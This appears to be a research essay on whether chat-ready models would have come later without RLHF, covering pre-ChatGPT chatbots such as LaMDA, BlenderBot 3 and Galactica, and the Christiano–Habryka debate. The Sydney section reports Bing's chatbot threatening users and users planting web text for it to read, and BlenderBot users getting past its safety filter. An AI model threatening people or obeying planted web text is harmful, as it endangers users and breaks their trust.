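
All of these projects had better base models than OpenAI had when it trained InstructGPT, and the quality of the base model affects how well light tuning works. In 2022, GPT-3 performed well below InstructGPT even with a prompt OpenAI had specially chosen. A year and a half later, the base Llama 2 model needed only a prompt to match its RLHF version. With Tülu 3's supervised data, moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters doubled the chat score.

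Labs didn't need RLHF to build stronger base models, however, so they would presumably have built them anyway. This part of the problem affects when supervised training would have been enough more than whether it would have been.

The other part, ChatGPT output in the pretraining data, is harder to correct for. People have posted large numbers of ChatGPT's answers on the web since late 2022. Gudibande and colleagues collected about 50,000 English conversations from ShareGPT alone, without using OpenAI's service. A base model trained on such pages has already learned from thousands of examples of an AI assistant at work. A short prompt or a few rules may only need to bring out that learned behavior, which would then be partly a result of the RLHF used to train ChatGPT.

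The experiments differ in how much ChatGPT output their base models could have seen in pretraining. Meta released LLaMA, the base model for LIMA, less than three months after ChatGPT, so it can have seen little, if any. According to Meta's model card, Llama 2's pretraining text stops at September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT transcripts are therefore unlikely to explain the results for LIMA or for the two 2023–2024 experiments on Llama 2. The results for Mistral and Llama 3.1 are more doubtful because those models came later.

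Some developers also add instruction data to pretraining on purpose, a practice Hewitt and colleagues describe as increasingly common. They included an early OLMo model in their tests because its developers had not deliberately done this, and got similar results. Newer models in the same family are less suitable for this test because Olmo 3's mid-training includes assistant data.

A cleaner test would start with a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT. One group of annotators would write demonstrations for it, and another would spend the same number of hours comparing its outputs for RLHF. *Olmo 3* comes with the data and checkpoints from every stage of training, so outside researchers could adapt its recipe for this test. However, annotators who know ChatGPT's style might still imitate it in their demonstrations or favor it in their comparisons.

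## Which chatbots were built without RLHF, and what held them back?

Google had a chatbot that could hold a sensible conversation by January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT's release, Google and Meta had built much larger ones without RLHF, and two former Google researchers had opened another to the public through their startup, Character.AI. None of them was nearly as successful as ChatGPT. The table also includes Galactica, Meta's model for scientists, and the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023.

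| System | Parameters | Training beyond ordinary text prediction | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google) | 2.6 billion | None | Google staff |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | Supervised, on rated conversations | Small groups in the US from August 2022, in three restricted demos |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | 175 billion | Supervised, on dialogue datasets and crowdworkers' corrections | US adults from August 2022 |
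| Character.AI | Not published | Not published | The public from September 2022 |
| Galactica (Meta) | 120 billion | Task prompts mixed into pretraining | The public, for three days in November 2022 |
| Bing chat, or "Sydney" (Microsoft) | Not published | Disputed | People on a waitlist from February 2023 |

### Meena

Meena began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) describes how Google trained it to predict the next token in 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Meena had no demonstrations or instructions to learn from.

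To test Meena, crowdworkers chatted with it about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns. They marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the researchers averaged the two percentages. Including specificity penalizes evasive replies. In a related test, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 35%, because its replies made sense 70% of the time but were never specific. Meena scored 72%, or 79% after the researchers added a filter and adjusted how it chose its words, compared with 86% for people.

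These conversations were much longer than the single requests in the FLAN and T0 tests, but the score mostly measures small talk. If someone says "I love tennis", a reply about Roger Federer counts as both sensible and specific. A model can score well without being able to write a summary or plan a trip.

Meena's developers wanted to release it, at least in a limited form. Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to a former product manager quoted in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Some employees also had in mind Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

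### How LaMDA chose its replies

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA. Its base model, which Google also used for FLAN, had learned from 1.56 trillion words, about half of the data being conversations from public forums. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, explain how Google turned this into a chatbot:

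1. **Collect ratings.** Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and other workers marked whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting. In another 8,000 conversations, some workers deliberately tried to provoke bad replies, and raters marked any that broke Google's safety rules.
2. **Teach the model to grade.** LaMDA learned to predict these ratings. The same network could then write a reply and estimate how people would rate it.
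3. **Select better conversations.** LaMDA graded 2.5 million turns of human conversation from its pretraining data. The researchers kept 800,000 good ones and fine-tuned the model on them.
4. **Filter and rank.** In use, LaMDA writes several candidate replies. The program discards any whose predicted safety is too low and sends the user the one with the highest value of

$$3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

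5. **Check facts.** Crowdworkers looked up claims in LaMDA's replies and rewrote them. LaMDA learned from these corrections to consult a search system, a calculator and a translator before answering.

In an invented example, one candidate reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three qualities, and another has 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4. The first scores 3.25 and the second 3.7, so LaMDA sends the second, although it is slightly less likely to make sense. LaMDA would reject the second reply, whatever its score, if it failed the safety check.

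The grader does much the same job as a reward model, but Google didn't use reinforcement learning to train LaMDA toward higher scores. Google used the grader to select human conversations for LaMDA to imitate and to choose among LaMDA's candidate replies during a chat.

LaMDA shows that a lab could make extensive use of human ratings without PPO, so it isn't an example of a chatbot built from demonstrations alone. Thoppilan and colleagues trace their safety filter to earlier chatbots, including Meena, so Google might well have built it even if OpenAI had never worked on RLHF.

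### How good was LaMDA?

This table shows how the two rounds of fine-tuning changed the 137-billion-parameter model. The figures are percentages of all replies, except for groundedness, which is the percentage supported by known sources among replies that make claims about the outside world.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
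| With quality and safety training | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 |
| With fact-checking as well (LaMDA) | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

These gains are large for the modest amount of compute used. Fine-tuning took 36 hours on 64 chips, while pretraining took almost 58 days on 1,024 chips.

Google tested safety on conversations in which people had tried to make the model misbehave, so the share of unsafe replies in ordinary use was probably below 4.8%. But a public chatbot attracts people who do exactly this. If each reply had an independent 4.8% chance of being unsafe, someone who sent ten provocative messages would get at least one unsafe reply with probability

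$$1 - 0.952^{10} \approx 39\%.$$

LaMDA also made things up. In one published conversation, it correctly explained that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, then added that he had brought back moon rocks. When Google had it answer questions as Mount Everest, about 30% of its replies contained claims that no known source supported. Even so, raters found 65% of its replies in that role helpful, compared with 18% for the base model.

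Other published examples include a pie recipe and a working Python function for reversing a string, so LaMDA could do at least some of what people later asked of ChatGPT. But the researchers chose these examples, and the quality ratings measured how interesting the conversation was rather than whether LaMDA completed tasks. The novelist Robin Sloan found Google's technology impressive at first and then disappointing, telling Fortune (2023) that "it really has no idea what's going on".

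### Why Google didn't release it

Google showed LaMDA to the public long before letting anyone use it. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented two recorded conversations in which it spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. According to Fox Business, the Google Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not allow a public demo.

Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed the model was sentient. He said the company decided against it after his claims caused controversy inside Google. Google later fired him.

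Google let people try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, but did not open it to the public for general tasks such as help with an essay. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reports that small groups of US users began to get access on August 25. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* describes three demos, in which users named a place to explore in their imagination, gave LaMDA a goal to break into smaller tasks, or talked with it about dogs. In an October post on its New Zealand blog (Google (2022)), Google was still inviting people to register their interest.

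Google's executives, its critics and its former employees have given several reasons for this caution:

- **Reputation.** Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Pichai and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* adds that Google was worried about answers that sounded right but were wrong.
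- **The search business.** Alba and Nylen (2023) report that the US Department of Justice, which was suing Google over its search monopoly, argued that the company had held back generative AI to protect that monopoly. Google's executives testified that they had been cautious because the technology was powerful and dangerous.
- **The lack of RLHF.** In April 2026 Pichai told the podcast Cheeky Pint that Google had restricted LaMDA in the 2022 app because "we didn't have an end-to-end version which was RLHF-ed". He said the version he had seen was "a lot more toxic" and that Google couldn't possibly have released it then.

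Pichai's statement is the most direct evidence that the absence of RLHF kept a major chatbot off the market, and he was in a position to know. But he was speaking more than three years later, and The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) describes him as disputing that Google had missed the first wave of chatbots. He also gave other reasons, saying that Google's work on search had given it a higher standard for product quality and that OpenAI may have seen the technology's promise sooner because it was working on programming tools with GitHub, a site for sharing code.

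Google's behavior after ChatGPT's release suggests that its standards were flexible. On February 6, 2023, less than ten weeks after the release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on De Freitas and Shazeer's technology. It said there was so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. The Justice Department took the quick announcement as evidence that Google could have acted earlier. Google may also have improved the model during those weeks, but it had little time to do so, and competition had clearly changed how much risk the company would accept.

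### Character.AI

De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in late 2021, frustrated that it would not release their chatbot. Pichai had asked them to stay but wouldn't promise a release. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". They incorporated Character Technologies in November 2021 and opened a public test version of Character.AI in September 2022, about ten weeks before ChatGPT came out. Users could talk to characters such as Socrates or a psychologist, or create their own.

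Character.AI had a simple chat interface, anyone could use it, and its founders had led the work on LaMDA. We don't know how the company trained it, so we can't use it as an example of a public chatbot built without RLHF, though it would otherwise be the best one available. The founders had used supervised training and a learned grader at Google, and we can only guess whether they did so again.

Its early history is better evidence about corporate caution. Its founders had spent about two years asking Google for permission to release a chatbot, and they released one within a year of starting their own company. A startup had no search business to protect. It could also present its chatbot as entertainment, and an invented fact does less harm in a conversation with a chatbot playing Socrates than in an answer from Google.

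### BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

Meta took more risks with public releases than Google did. In August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3 on a website where any adult in the United States could chat with it. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta used supervised training to fine-tune its OPT model. It trained the model on datasets of questions, small talk and task-oriented dialogue, and on corrections from crowdworkers, who had pointed out where earlier chatbots went wrong and suggested better search queries or replies.

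BlenderBot 3 could search the web and keep notes on what a user had told it. It checked each user message and planned reply with a separate classifier and a list of forbidden words, and changed the subject if either looked unsafe.

Fine-tuning improved the model. Crowdworkers who asked for help with a task over several turns judged 64.8% of BlenderBot 3's replies good, compared with 43.0% for OPT with worked examples in its prompt. The researchers also compared BlenderBot 3 with text-davinci-002 (OpenAI's FeedME model) on questions about recent news. Raters found BlenderBot 3's answer more current 82% of the time, as expected from a chatbot with a search engine. They were evenly split on which answer was more interesting or true, but found text-davinci-002's more sensible 57% of the time. Neither model was trained with PPO, so RLHF with PPO can't explain the difference.

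Members of the public flagged only 0.16% of the large model's messages as rude or inappropriate, or about 15 out of 9,197. But they gave no feedback on about 93% of messages, so the true rate could be much higher. Even at 0.16%, a service that sent a million messages a day would produce 1,600 such replies daily. The users were far ruder than the model. Crowdworkers who rated a sample of users' messages judged 31% of them bad, and 42% of those rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all user messages.

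BlenderBot 3 became known for those few replies. Within days, journalists reported that it had insulted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and repeated false claims about the 2020 US presidential election. Shuster and colleagues had warned, with published examples, that users could still get past the safety filter.

Meta's second attempt, Galactica, went worse. The company designed it to help scientists find and organize knowledge, and trained it mostly on 48 million scientific papers. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, put some examples of particular tasks into the pretraining data instead of leaving them all for a later stage. These examples made up 0.3% of the 106 billion tokens. The model knew a great deal for its size, completing 68.2% of a set of equations correctly, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3.

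Meta opened a public demo of Galactica on November 15, 2022 and closed it three days later, after scientists posted examples of confident nonsense, including nonexistent papers credited to real researchers. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented references. Galactica had a harder audience, because Meta had offered it as a source of scientific knowledge and the first people to try it were experts who could spot the errors. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and listed its weaknesses on the day of release.

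### The dispute over Sydney

Microsoft began testing its Bing chatbot with the public in February 2023. Users soon discovered its internal name, Sydney, and found that in long conversations it could become hostile, declare its love for them or make threats. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka cited Microsoft's Sydney chatbot as evidence that RLHF had mattered a great deal. He relied on a guess by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that Microsoft had trained Sydney on chat transcripts with supervised learning instead of using OpenAI's RLHF process. If the guess was right, Habryka wrote, RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an "economically unviable" one.

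Another commenter accepted Branwen's account but concluded that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, and that supervised training on highly rated data could have done much better. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and the LaMDA of early 2022 did not, and neither of them had used RLHF. Habryka thought this plausible but remained skeptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would still be substantially more catastrophic than ChatGPT's.

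The reply is convincing about repetition, which supervised training evidently does not make inevitable. It is less convincing about hostility and threats. Google let people try LaMDA only in three narrow demos, and text-davinci-002 was mainly a tool for developers, so neither had crowds of users trying to produce a scandal. Sydney also read web pages, and another commenter pointed out that users were deliberately putting text online for it to find. ChatGPT could not be attacked this way because it had no search engine at the time.

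In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4, customized for search. This ruled out a weak base model as the cause of Sydney's behavior. Microsoft did not say in the confirmation how it had tuned the model or whether it had used RLHF, so Habryka's argument still depends on a guess about the training.

"Economically unviable" was also too strong, since Microsoft shortened Sydney's conversations and kept the service running. A company determined to compete could put up with some very embarrassing failures, which Google had not been willing to risk a year earlier.

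### Weaker models, worse outputs or more caution?

Christiano replied to Habryka that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was their base models, which were far weaker than GPT-3.5. This is true of Meena, which was tiny by comparison, and very probably of BlenderBot 3. The largest BlenderBot 3 was built on OPT. Even after instruction tuning, OPT scored far below text-davinci-002 on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, and RLHF would not have given BlenderBot 3 the knowledge it lacked.

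A weaker base model doesn't explain Google's position as well. LaMDA's base model was probably weaker than GPT-3.5, but by October 2022 Google also had Flan-PaLM, which beat text-davinci-002 on the same test. Google could have tuned a PaLM model on conversations and put it on a website. It had the computing power and the rated dialogues, and had already tuned LaMDA this way.

Habryka thinks the main obstacle was bad outputs. He argues that supervised training would have made it much harder to control a chatbot in detail, including keeping it from saying controversial things. A third commenter took a middle position, guessing that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives bad ones. The commenter also guessed that companies decide what to release largely by how often a model gives bad answers.

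LaMDA, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica could all produce impressive answers, but their worst answers caused trouble. RLHF may not have been the only way to reduce these. Training and filtering based on 8,000 rated conversations cut LaMDA's unsafe replies from 12% to 4.8%, and Thoppilan and colleagues expected more data to bring further improvement. The later Tülu 3 results also suggest that supervised training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests if it has enough examples.

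Companies differ in how many bad outputs they will tolerate. Google, which earned most of its revenue from people trusting its search results, tolerated very few until a competitor forced it to act. This makes Pichai's explanation hard to separate from the others. RLHF might have made LaMDA safe enough to release in 2022, but a less cautious company might have released it without RLHF.

Poor interfaces explain only part of what held these chatbots back. The interface probably mattered for text-davinci-002, which most people never saw, and Google's three demos gave users little idea of what LaMDA could do. One commenter thought ChatGPT's main advantage over earlier models was a convenient, free chat window. But BlenderBot 3 had a free chat window almost four months earlier and did not catch on, which suggests that the interface helped only if the model was already worth talking to.

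Before ChatGPT, nobody is known to have combined a base model as strong as GPT-3.5, supervised training on good conversations, and a free website open to everyone. Christiano believes a chatbot with all three would have had a very similar effect to ChatGPT's. Google came closest to having all the parts, but it never put them together, for reasons that had as much to do with its business as with its models.

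## How much later would chat-ready models have come without RLHF?

Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in early 2023 about how much RLHF had sped up AI progress, and several people close to the events have since given their views. The figures they published concern how much sooner powerful AI will arrive, not how much later the first chat-ready model would have appeared without RLHF. The dates of projects outside OpenAI allow a rough estimate of that delay, which is about seven months under moderate assumptions and from zero to two years under others.

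### What Christiano and Habryka disagree about

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and the comments below it, Christiano attributes ChatGPT's impact to OpenAI training it to talk directly with users, making it easy to try, and releasing it when few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thinks the effect "would have been very similar" with supervised training on good dialogues. He also thinks the public would soon have caught up anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. That release came in March 2023, so his argument implies a delay of at most three and a half months.

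Christiano also thinks other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He says the most likely world without it is one where cruder methods work just as well. Either way the delay looks short, because labs would have had a good substitute or a strong reason to invent RLHF, though inventing it could have taken a while. OpenAI's larger team for fine-tuning language models began in 2018, finished its first RLHF project in 2019 and published InstructGPT in 2022. Christiano admits that his early schedule was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

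Habryka sees RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He puts the gap between them at a year and a half and takes it as evidence that the step wasn't inevitable. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which would strengthen his case if the base model had stayed the same. But OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a stronger model that it finished training only in early 2022. Much of the gap was spent waiting for a better base model, and RLHF could explain less than a year of it.

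They also disagree about data. Habryka expects that good supervised data would have been painful to collect and would have given developers less control over what a chatbot said. Christiano replies that OpenAI probably collected such data anyway, and that a demonstration specifies the desired behavior more precisely than a rating does. He concedes that supervised fine-tuning gives worse results than RLHF. Both therefore accept that RLHF makes a better assistant, and their main disagreement is whether one trained only with supervised fine-tuning would have been good enough to launch.

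Later experience supports Christiano on the cost of data. Training on 30 sample dialogues made LIMA better at conversation, and Meta paid for fewer than 28,000 demonstrations before it switched to comparisons. Habryka's worry about controlling bad outputs is harder to dismiss, because LIMA responded unsafely to four of the ten malicious requests in its developers' test.

Habryka also recalls two years of earlier arguments that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. As he remembers it, Christiano answered that if this were true, more capabilities researchers would already be working on RLHF. ChatGPT's success suggests that the number of capabilities researchers working on RLHF was a poor guide to its value. But it also weakens Habryka's own argument from the fact that almost no other lab had an RLHF team, because labs had little reason to build one before anyone knew how popular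 a good chatbot would be.

John Schulman, who led the team behind ChatGPT, told UC Berkeley's Kara Manke that its popularity surprised him and that few people at OpenAI had been excited about it before the release.

### What insiders have said since

Schulman gave a fuller account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024. His team had built WebGPT, which answered questions by searching the web, and found that people wanted to ask follow-up questions. So they made the next version conversational, built it on GPT-3.5, and worked on it for most of 2022. Friends and family used it for a while before its public release.

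OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August. The first instruction-tuned versions sometimes gave amazing answers, but they also made things up and could be "pretty unhinged." Excitement about them drew attention away from the chat project for a time. This is a reason to doubt Christiano's argument about timing, which suggests that GPT-4 would have automatically produced a chat-ready model.

The conversational format also helped, for reasons that have little to do with reinforcement learning. Schulman says that completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" confused both the model and the contractors labeling data. The contractors had a much clearer idea of how a helpful robot should behave in a chat, so their data gave the model a more consistent personality. A lab using only supervised training could have benefited from this too.

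Patel asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman replied that if GPT-3.5 had been available there, "you could have made something decently close." But he didn't think one round of training on human-written answers would have been enough, because it is hard for a model to match such answers perfectly. Without reinforcement learning, he would have wanted several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers and trained it on the corrected versions. He called this process "a bit more like RL" and the whole job "non-trivial."

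This is probably the best testimony on the question, because Schulman knew what OpenAI had tried and, as a reinforcement learning researcher, had no obvious reason to play down his own field. He supports Christiano's claim that supervised training could have come close, but not the idea that writing some good dialogues would have been enough. He also assumed access to GPT-3.5 and knowledge of what ChatGPT would look like, and a rival in 2022 had neither.

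Christiano's view changed little. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, he said he had expected RLHF to happen at some point, so his work was "mostly a case of acceleration." He had become less sure about when the public would have noticed AI without ChatGPT. He thought GPT-4 had a reasonable chance of drawing the same attention, and that if it hadn't, GPT-4.5 might have. He must have meant whatever model came after GPT-4, since OpenAI didn't release one called GPT-4.5 until February 2025.

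Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, sides with Habryka in *What just happened?* (2026). He cites OpenAI's finding that raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, and assumes the larger model had supervised tuning. But OpenAI mentions only GPT-3, which normally means the untuned model. A better comparison is the supervised baseline of the same size, which InstructGPT beat 73.4% of the time. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the supervised model was too poor to launch.

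Ngo's other main example is Microsoft's Sydney. He states as fact that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, which Habryka had only guessed when he used the example. Ngo's strongest contribution is his report that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and that a researcher on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web." WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and RLHF fine-tuning, and several of the people who worked on it were motivated by alignment. RLHF was therefore part of the project ChatGPT grew out of, rather than something OpenAI added to a finished chatbot.

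Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line," according to NDTV. He added that the chatbot still had many problems in late 2022. His remarks suggest a launch in the first half of 2023, but that chatbot might still have used RLHF. Google could read OpenAI's papers, and Pichai has separately named the lack of an RLHF version as a reason for holding LaMDA back.

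### What the published numbers measure

Three published estimates sound like answers to the question of delay. All of them describe the arrival of powerful AI.

| Who | What didn't happen | How much later powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

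Christiano calls the first figure a wild guess. He thinks he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while at OpenAI. Over four years, 0.3% comes to about four days, so the two parts of his guess are consistent. His guess covers his own work, including work unrelated to RLHF, but not the work of the rest of the RLHF team.

The other two estimates came from an argument over Habryka's claim that ChatGPT's effect was like adding $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano found this unreasonable at first, partly because he was thinking of a narrower category of spending. Habryka then explained that he meant all AI investment, including large companies' internal spending, and guessed that the 2023 total was $200–500 billion. Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of that, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree.

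Habryka's defense of the $10 billion started from how much AI investment varies. He guessed that it might swing by 50% from year to year, with about half the swing due to products, which gives $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of this. Christiano had objected that so many things influence investment that effects of this size would add up to far more than the real variation. He later pointed out a flaw in that objection. When causes are independent, their variances add, not their sizes:

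$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2.$$

If total investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes that each move it by $10 billion could produce that variation, because $100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$. A single very successful product could easily be one of those causes.

Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high, and calculated that if four large technology companies had each spent $50 billion on AI in 2023, each would have been paying for about 55,000 extra people and their equipment. The commenter guessed that the major companies spent $50 billion combined. A smaller total would make the same $10 billion a larger share, so the correction doesn't clearly favor either side.

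Christiano guessed that a lasting 2–5% rise in investment would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, and that a one-year rise would do so by less than a week. His overall estimate for the release of ChatGPT is 1–4 weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly toward advanced AI, and so count for three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's range by three to five gives 3–20 weeks, which covers Habryka's whole range, so their disagreement about time could come entirely from where the money went.

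Both ranges estimate the effect of releasing ChatGPT at all, not the effect of RLHF alone. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4–8 weeks. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after analysts reported that it had the fastest-growing user base on record. Christiano didn't give a share for RLHF, but if a ChatGPT trained only with supervised learning would have had nearly the same effect, RLHF's share of his 1–4 weeks would be small.

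Shares like these also need careful interpretation. One commenter noted that if two founders were both indispensable to a company, each can truthfully claim all of its impact. RLHF, GPT-3.5 and the free website could each have been necessary for ChatGPT's success. In that case, crediting half of the success to RLHF doesn't mean the other half would have happened without it.

A delay in chatbots could cause a much shorter delay in powerful AI. Researchers would have kept improving base models in the meantime, and investment might have risen faster once people saw what the models could do. In the 2023 podcast, Christiano guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, faster progress later would cancel half to two-thirds of the delay, leaving four to six months.

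Ngo distrusts this reasoning. He observes that safety researchers have used it to excuse speeding up algorithmic progress, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. If he is right, a delay in chatbots would have delayed powerful AI by more than this reasoning implies.

### Dating the ingredients

We can estimate the delay for chatbots themselves by listing what a chat-ready model needs and finding when each part first appeared outside AI safety teams.

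| Ingredient | Earliest source outside safety teams | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A base model about as capable as GPT-3.5 | PaLM (Google) | April 2022 |
| Instruction tuning | Natural Instructions | April 2021 |
| Open-ended requests with good answers | LaMDA's conversations, or Self-Instruct | January 2022 or December 2022 |
| Control of bad outputs | LaMDA's safety filter | January 2022 |
| A company willing to let the public in | Meta, with BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 |

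Some of these dates involve judgment. PaLM qualifies because, after instruction tuning, it beat OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on difficult tests. The third ingredient has two dates because LaMDA's training data was mostly conversation for its own sake, while people asked ChatGPT to do things. Self-Instruct covered practical requests but came out three weeks after ChatGPT.

Let $t_i$ be the date of ingredient $i$, $L$ the time a company needs to combine them into a product, and $t_0$ the end of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The delay is

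$$D = \max_i(t_i) + L - t_0.$$

The date of chat-ready models depends only on the last ingredient to arrive. An earlier ingredient could have arrived later without changing that date, as long as it didn't become the last.

A few examples suggest a value for $L$. Google announced Bard ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, though its staff still had questions about the product in March. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) describes an effort to explain that Bard was "not search." Three months is therefore about as fast as a large company could go, and Google was responding to a threat that wouldn't have existed without ChatGPT. Others worked at a more ordinary pace. Character.AI's founders took ten months from incorporating their company to opening a public test, and Schulman's team needed most of a year. Both had to build some of the ingredients in that time,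 so a company that already had everything might have taken around six months.

### Low, middle and high cases

The cases below are illustrations, with dates rounded to the ends of months. They leave out OpenAI's instruction and chat models but assume other labs could still use the original GPT-3 and learn from it.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended data | January 2022 | December 2022 | April 2023 |
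| Control of bad outputs | January 2022 | January 2022 | December 2023 |
| Latest ingredient | August 2022 (a willing company) | December 2022 (data) | December 2023 (control) |
| Time to combine them | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| First chat-ready model | November 2022 | June 2023 | December 2024 |
| Delay | None | 7 months | 25 months |

In the low case, data like LaMDA's is good enough and a company moves as fast as Google did under pressure. That speed is hard to believe without a rival to chase. In the middle case, chat-ready models don't arrive until there is data like Self-Instruct's. In the high case, they don't arrive until there are conversations written by people, like those in OpenAssistant, which came out in April 2023.

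The high case also assumes that Habryka is right about bad outputs, and that no company would have kept a general chatbot open before someone reinvented RLHF or something close to it. December 2023 is a guess that gives a lab two years from January 2022, when Google described LaMDA's learned grader. OpenAI took more than three years to go from its first larger team to InstructGPT, but it began with far weaker language models.

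Changing one assumption at a time in the middle case shows how much each matters:

| Assumption changed | Delay with the favorable value | Delay with the unfavorable value |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended data | 3 months | 11 months |
| Time to combine the ingredients | 4 months | 13 months |
| Control of bad outputs | 7 months | 19 months |

The estimated delay depends most on whether filters and supervised examples were enough to control bad outputs. If they were, labs already had them, and the delay depends on data and effort. If they weren't, the delay grows to the time needed to reinvent RLHF, which better training conversations would have done little to shorten.

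Evidence from after 2022 makes the unfavorable value less likely but doesn't rule it out. Supervised training made Tülu 3 safer on tests than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that training relied partly on answers from feedback-trained models, which wouldn't have existed in this scenario. Microsoft's decision to keep Sydney running suggests that a company might also have simply tolerated the bad outputs.

The calculation assumes the ingredients would have appeared on the same dates whatever OpenAI did, which probably understates the delay in one respect. The Self-Instruct team measured its work against OpenAI's instruct models. Without that example, the team might have started later or aimed at research tasks instead.

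### When would steerable models have arrived?

A model can be steerable even if its bad outputs aren't controlled and no company is willing to release it to the public. Google and others had probably produced a steerable model without RLHF by the time ChatGPT was released. The answer is less reassuring if we compare with the instruction-following models that OpenAI had offered to customers in January 2021, well before ChatGPT.

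| Case | First steerable model outside OpenAI | Compared with ChatGPT | Compared with OpenAI's first instruct models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | FLAN, September 2021 | 14 months earlier | 8 months later |
| Middle | Flan-PaLM, October 2022 | 1 month earlier | 21 months later |
| High | A product based on Self-Instruct, March 2023 | 4 months later | 26 months later |

The estimated delay depends on how strictly one applies the definition of "chat-ready." FLAN qualifies if handling requests that resemble research tasks is enough. Flan-PaLM fits the definition better, because human raters found its answers to open-ended prompts more usable than the base model's. The high estimate assumes chat-ready models would have come three months after a model trained on practical requests, to allow time to turn it into a product.

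The last column is probably too pessimistic for a world that lacked only RLHF. OpenAI trained its first instruct models without reinforcement learning, and Schulman says the work was meant to make base models "easier to prompt," which any company selling access to base models would want. The RLHF team members who seem to have started this work might have done so anyway, or someone else at OpenAI might have.

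### Removing RLHF and removing the people

The estimates so far leave out all of OpenAI's assistant models. If we remove only RLHF and keep the company's staff, base models and plans, the delay should be shorter. OpenAI had GPT-3.5 from early 2022 and a team already working on chat, but it would have needed the repeated rounds of supervised training that Schulman described. If those had taken three months longer than reinforcement learning did, ChatGPT would have come out around the end of February 2023.

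OpenAI would also have been well placed to reinvent RLHF if supervised training had failed. Schulman had led the development of PPO before anyone applied it to language models, and he turned to language models after GPT-3. So even if Habryka is right about bad outputs, a two-year delay seems too long for a lab with that expertise.

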